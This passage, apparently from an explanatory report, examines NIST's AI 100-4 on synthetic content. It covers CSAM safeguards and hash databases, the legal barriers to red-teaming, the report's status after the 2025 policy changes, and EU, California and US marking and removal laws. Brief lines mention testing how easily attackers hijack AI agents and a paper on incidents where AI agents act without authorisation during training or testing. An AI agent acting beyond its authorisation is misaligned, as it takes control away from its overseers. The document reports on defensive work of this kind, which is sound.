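A model is more likely to be able to produce abusive images if it was trained on them. Researchers found real CSAM in LAION-5B, a widely used collection of captioned images from the web, even though its developers had tried to remove sexually explicit and harmful material. Developers can screen such collections with classifiers, leave out websites known to host abuse, or use only vetted sources such as licensed stock photographs. Vetted sources are expensive and may not supply enough data for a large model. Strict filters also remove harmless pictures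 and can make the model worse at unrelated tasks. NIST adds that even a model trained on clean data may be able to produce abusive images.

A company can also check what users ask for. The simplest method is a list of blocked words, which can't consider context and may reject innocent requests. Classifiers are more flexible, but they depend on consistent labelling by people, who make mistakes. NIST cites a study in which most adults saw Black girls aged 5 to 14 as more adult-like than white girls of the same age, a bias that could affect how reviewers label images of children. Finally, a company can check each image before showing it to the user. In 2024, there was little public information about how companies trained these filters or what the filters blocked.

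All of these measures work less well for NCII, because of the consent problem the Center for Democracy & Technology had raised. Someone may even agree to an image being made but not to it being shared, and no one could tell that from the picture.

### Shared hash databases

Once someone has identified an abusive image, platforms can find copies without sharing the image itself by comparing the hash of each upload with a shared database of hashes. Cryptographic hashes find only exact copies, while perceptual hashes also find altered ones but produce some false matches. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which receives reports of CSAM in the US, has begun adding AI-generated images to its database. Adults whose intimate images are shared usually have to identify the images themselves, for instance through the service StopNCII.org. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms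 to remove such images at a victim's request.

AI 100-4 says that hashing "will prevent all harms", but a "not" is evidently missing, because the rest of the sentence describes how hashing could reduce them. Hashing can't stop the first publication of an image. Hash databases also need human reviewers, for whom the work can be traumatic, and generators can produce new images faster than reviewers can assess them. The databases need good security too, because AI models can partly reconstruct pictures from some perceptual hashes.

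### The legal obstacle to testing

Developers normally test safeguards by trying to defeat them, a practice called red-teaming. Doing this for CSAM can be a crime, because US law generally prohibits producing, possessing or accessing the material. NIST noted in 2024 that companies had no legal immunity for tests that might generate it. The same restrictions make it harder to train and check the classifiers that filters rely on.

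One possible way around this is to test a model only on lawful material and infer from its other abilities whether it could produce abusive images. Researchers did not yet know how reliable such inferences were. NIST called for work on this kind of assessment and on how the law affects testing. Until then, a company could have good reason to believe that its safeguards worked but be unable to test them directly.

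## The report's official status and influence, January 2025 to December 2026

AI 100-4 recommended more research on most of the techniques it covered, but two months after NIST published it, President Trump revoked the order that had called for the report. It is still a NIST publication, though no order now requires anyone to update it. Much of the pressure on companies to mark AI-generated content comes from laws in Europe and California.

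### What the revocation ended

NIST wrote AI 100-4 under Executive Order 14110, which Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Three days later, he signed Executive Order 14179, ordering officials to review everything agencies had done under the old order, so the review covered AI 100-4. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind anything that conflicted with the new policy of strengthening American dominance in AI.

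Revoking an order doesn't withdraw what agencies have already published, so the revocation mainly affected the unfinished steps of section 4.5. OMB does not appear to have issued the instructions on labelling official content, and the procurement council does not appear to have proposed the related changes to purchasing rules. The government therefore appears to have completed at most two of the four steps, and only if AI 100-4 counts as the guidance that paragraph (b) required.

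The revocation also ended the duty to update that guidance periodically, which matters because many of the report's figures describe detectors and generators from 2024 or earlier. Even without a presidential order, the IOGAN Act of 2020 directs NIST to support research on measurements and standards for tools that examine synthetic or manipulated content. But the act doesn't require a survey like AI 100-4, so a second edition would be NIST's choice.

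### From AISI to CAISI

In June 2025, the Commerce Department renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In a March 2026 presentation, NIST (2026) listed five focus areas for the center: spreading the use of AI in the US economy, encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, tracking competition with China, helping companies deploy AI securely, and protecting American AI from adversaries. Synthetic content, once a priority of the institute, was not among them. The center's projects included testing models for dangerous cyber, chemical and biological capabilities and measuring how easily attackers could hijack AI agents.

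The work on deepfakes continued in another part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, whose GenAI programme runs the detector tests described in the previous section. The change of name therefore separated NIST's research on synthetic content from the agency's best-known AI body.

In 2026, a Republican senator wrote to two White House officials about press reports that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its tests of frontier models (Budd, 2026). Budd asked the officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible. The dispute was about test results rather than guidance, and CAISI has issued guidance since.

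### The AI Action Plan and deepfakes in court

The White House's AI Action Plan, released on 23 July 2025, recommends more than 90 federal actions and names NIST in over 25 of them. Its section on synthetic media is much narrower than section 4.5 of Executive Order 14110 was. It deals mainly with fake evidence in legal proceedings and doesn't propose that companies mark AI-generated content when they produce it.

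Morrison Foerster's *New Federal AI Action Plan Prioritizes Deregulation, Infrastructure, and Global Leadership* summarises a recommendation that NIST consider expanding a deepfake evaluation programme called Guardians of Forensic Evidence to produce a formal guideline and a voluntary benchmark for forensic tools. Biometric Update's *White House AI Action Plan charts high stakes path to global dominance* describes another recommendation, that the Justice Department explore ways to authenticate evidence, including a version of a proposed Rule 901(c) of the Federal Rules of Evidence.

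Under the existing rule, someone who offers a photograph as evidence only has to show enough for a jury reasonably to find that it is genuine. A witness who says "that is my street on the day of the flood" will often be enough. The proposed rule would add a second stage for suspected deepfakes:

1. The opposing side would have to show that a jury could reasonably find that AI had fabricated or altered the photograph.
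2. The side offering it would then have to persuade the judge that it was more likely than not authentic.

Suppose a homeowner used the flood picture to support an insurance claim. The insurer might first question the picture using a content-based detector, and the homeowner might respond with a signature from the camera. A judge would have good reason not to rely on the detector alone, because even the best one in Ding and colleagues' tests often flagged real pictures.

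NIST described much the same problem in its presentation, saying that the US lacked standard guidelines for examining deepfakes and that limited benchmarking had left people with little trust in the available tools. NIST planned to set up a working group of forensic specialists, consult Secret Service experts and release a first kit of tools, data and benchmarks in September 2026. This plan is among the government's later work closest to what AI 100-4 recommended, because it would test whether detectors are reliable enough for a particular use. But it is for trained examiners, whereas AI 100-4 also covered what ordinary viewers need.

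The Action Plan also recommends that NIST remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its AI Risk Management Framework, a separate voluntary guide. The recommendation doesn't cover AI 100-4. In March 2026, NIST still listed the revised framework as forthcoming.

### Does AI 100-4 still stand?

In July 2026, a year and a half after Executive Order 14110 was revoked, NIST still listed AI 100-4 in its catalogue, with no notice that it had withdrawn or revised the report. This listing is the best evidence that the report remains an official NIST publication.

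NIST edited its catalogue entry for the report between November 2025 and July 2026. The earlier version lists three authors, Bilva Chandra, Jesse Dunietz and Kathleen Roberts. The later one adds Yooyoung Lee, Peter Fontana, and George Awad, who also led the plan for testing image detectors. NIST may not have reconsidered the report's contents, but the edit makes it less likely that the entry survived only because nobody had looked at it.

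NIST also lists the AI 100 reports among its current publication series. This is weaker evidence, because the agency last updated that list in March 2025, and the list still describes another series as the work of the AI Safety Institute.

NIST has published only one final edition of AI 100-4. It has updated AI 100-2, a sister report on attacks against AI systems, more regularly. NIST published that report in January 2024 and released a revised edition in 2025 with an updated section on generative AI. A further draft followed in November 2026.

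### "Super Intelligence" and the SP 2400 series

That new draft of AI 100-2 has a different kind of number and hardly uses the term "AI" because of Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed on 29 September 2026 and the White House published as *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence", or SI, in place of "Artificial Intelligence" in their official communications.

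The law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), explains that the change applies only to new material, so AI 100-4 keeps its title and wording unless NIST changes them. The new term covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, although the order asks the president's science adviser to propose a new definition to Congress.

By the following day, NIST had adopted the term and retitled its main AI page *Super intelligence* (2017), which keeps its original publication date. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, the name it uses in NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). That October paper sets out ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without authorisation during training or testing. In November, CAISSI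 requested comments on another draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). In December, Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026) reported that some other agencies still used "AI".

Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues' *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), numbered SP 2400-102, is a draft of the new version of AI 100-2. In the announcement, NIST calls the AI 100-2 series "historical". The draft concentrates on attacks against AI agents, and the public can comment until 18 December (NIST, 2026).

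AI 100-4 has no known successor in the SP 2400 series. A new edition would be SP 2400-104 if NIST followed the same numbering pattern. The July catalogue entry did not describe AI 100-4 as historical, but that entry predates the new series. For now, AI 100-4 remains NIST's main survey of the subject, though the agency may be phasing out the report's numbering system.

The change in vocabulary could cause small practical problems. Someone looking for NIST's latest work may have to search for both terms, and Wiley Rein warns that federal terminology could diverge from the wording of international standards and state laws. Such divergence would be especially inconvenient for provenance labels, which are meant to give people in many countries the same information.

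### Who has used the report?

There is little clear evidence that the final version has influenced others. Some of the documents that name it only describe it. Baker McKenzie's *United States AI Safety Institute Releases Its First Synthetic Content Guidance Report*, for example, is a law firm's summary for people who follow technology regulation. In a report on synthetic content and proposed US laws, the Future of Privacy Forum lists its comment on AI 100-4 among its earlier work. This shows that the group took part in the consultation, but not that it relied on the final version.

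A month before the final version of AI 100-4 came out, NIST (2024) invited researchers and funders to contact the AI Safety Institute about work on synthetic content, and expressed particular interest in the risks that the report outlined. After the institute changed its focus, it was no longer clear who would handle responses to that invitation.

Companies have done some of what AI 100-4 suggested, but not necessarily because of it. Before NIST published the final report, OpenAI was already attaching C2PA metadata to images and Google DeepMind had launched SynthID.

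The final version of AI 100-4 also came too late to influence the original text of the EU's AI Act, adopted in June 2024, or California's AI Transparency Act, enacted that September. NIST had released a draft in April, but the EU's negotiators had settled the main terms of their law months earlier.

### Marking and removal laws

These laws require some of what AI 100-4 only describes.

| Law | Who has to act | What they have to do | When the duty began |
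|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(2) | Providers of AI systems that generate content | Mark images, video, audio and text in a form that machines can read and detect | 2 August 2026, or 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market |
| California AI Transparency Act | Companies whose generators have over 1 million monthly users | Put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, offer users a visible label and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026, moved from 1 January |
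| Take It Down Act (US) | Platforms that host users' content | Remove non-consensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request | 19 May 2026 |

Article 50(2) requires marking methods to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Providers can consider cost and the limitations of each type of content. They don't have to mark the output of tools that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied. A company that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small businesses.

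Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act doesn't specify which marking techniques are good enough. A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies show that they comply. The first draft, which the European Commission published in December 2025, called for several layers of marking because no single technique was sufficient, a conclusion NIST had already reached. A company can ignore NIST's advice without legal consequences, but one that rejects the EU code still has to satisfy Article 50(2) in some other way.

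California's law does not cover text, the medium in which NIST found watermarks hardest to apply. It requires the hidden disclosure to identify the company, the AI system and the time of creation. Companies can be liable for $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A company's detection tool only has to recognise content from its own systems, so a fact-checker could still need several tools to check one picture.

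An amendment signed in October 2025 delayed the law's start and extended it to other kinds of business. From January 2027, large online platforms must look for provenance data in the content people post, show users what they find and avoid knowingly stripping it out. Websites that host AI models for download may not knowingly offer generators that don't add the required disclosures. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users record provenance when they take a picture.

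These additions address gaps that AI 100-4 described: stripped metadata, unmarked output from downloaded models and unsigned photographs. In the flood example, California's original law would have applied only when the image generator made the picture. The amended law also applies when someone posts it, but it still can't prevent a false caption.

The Take It Down Act, which Congress passed in 2025, makes it a crime to publish non-consensual intimate images, including realistic AI-generated ones. It also requires platforms to remove these images, and the Federal Trade Commission enforces that requirement. A victim doesn't have to prove that AI made the image, so the law can work even when detectors fail. This fits NIST's finding that provenance labels do little to reduce the harm from such images. But platforms generally act only after someone has found and reported the image.

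### The federal challenge to state laws

The federal government also opposes laws like California's. In his December 2025 order on state AI laws (Federal Register, 2025), Trump argued that 50 sets of rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups. He told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. The department's list had to include laws that might force AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment.

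California's AI Transparency Act is a possible target because it compels companies to disclose that their systems made a picture. The state could reply that the disclosure is a short factual statement rather than an opinion. The order can't repeal a state law, so companies have to comply unless a lawsuit against the act succeeds or a federal law overrides it.

The order directed the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission to begin considering a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would replace conflicting state requirements. Under the order, the administration's proposed legislation should not override state child safety laws. That exception could protect state laws against AI-generated CSAM, but probably not a general requirement to watermark pictures.

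### Should marking be voluntary?

The main argument for voluntary guidance is that the techniques are immature. A law requiring a particular watermark could commit companies to a method that researchers break the following year. Small developers might struggle with the cost, and people using downloaded models could ignore the rule. Requiring labels could also make people distrust genuine content if its provenance records were broken. A survey like AI 100-4 can explain these problems without forcing companies to act before anyone has solved them.

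The case for mandates is that companies may not adopt even a useful technique if it puts them at a disadvantage. Text watermarks are the clearest example, because Anthropic and OpenAI moved to mark text only when EU law applied to their competitors too. Guidance alone could not have assured them that their competitors would do the same.

Images are a less clear case. OpenAI and Google began marking them well before the EU duty took effect, which suggests that voluntary action can work where marks are easier to add and users barely notice them. But the companies knew that regulation was coming, so it is hard to tell how much they would have done without it.

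On this evidence, there is a good case for requiring large AI companies to mark their output, provided the law lets them change methods as better ones appear. The case for requiring others to act on the results is much weaker. Requiring a text watermark by law doesn't make the watermark easier to detect once someone has edited the text.

Mandates also make independent measurement more important. A regulator enforcing Article 50(2) has to decide whether a mark that survives light editing but not a paraphrase is "robust" enough, and a company's own tests are a poor basis for that decision. NIST has the expertise to develop common tests, though it can't enforce the results. Its new challenge on image watermarks could help develop them, even if the agency never updates AI 100-4.
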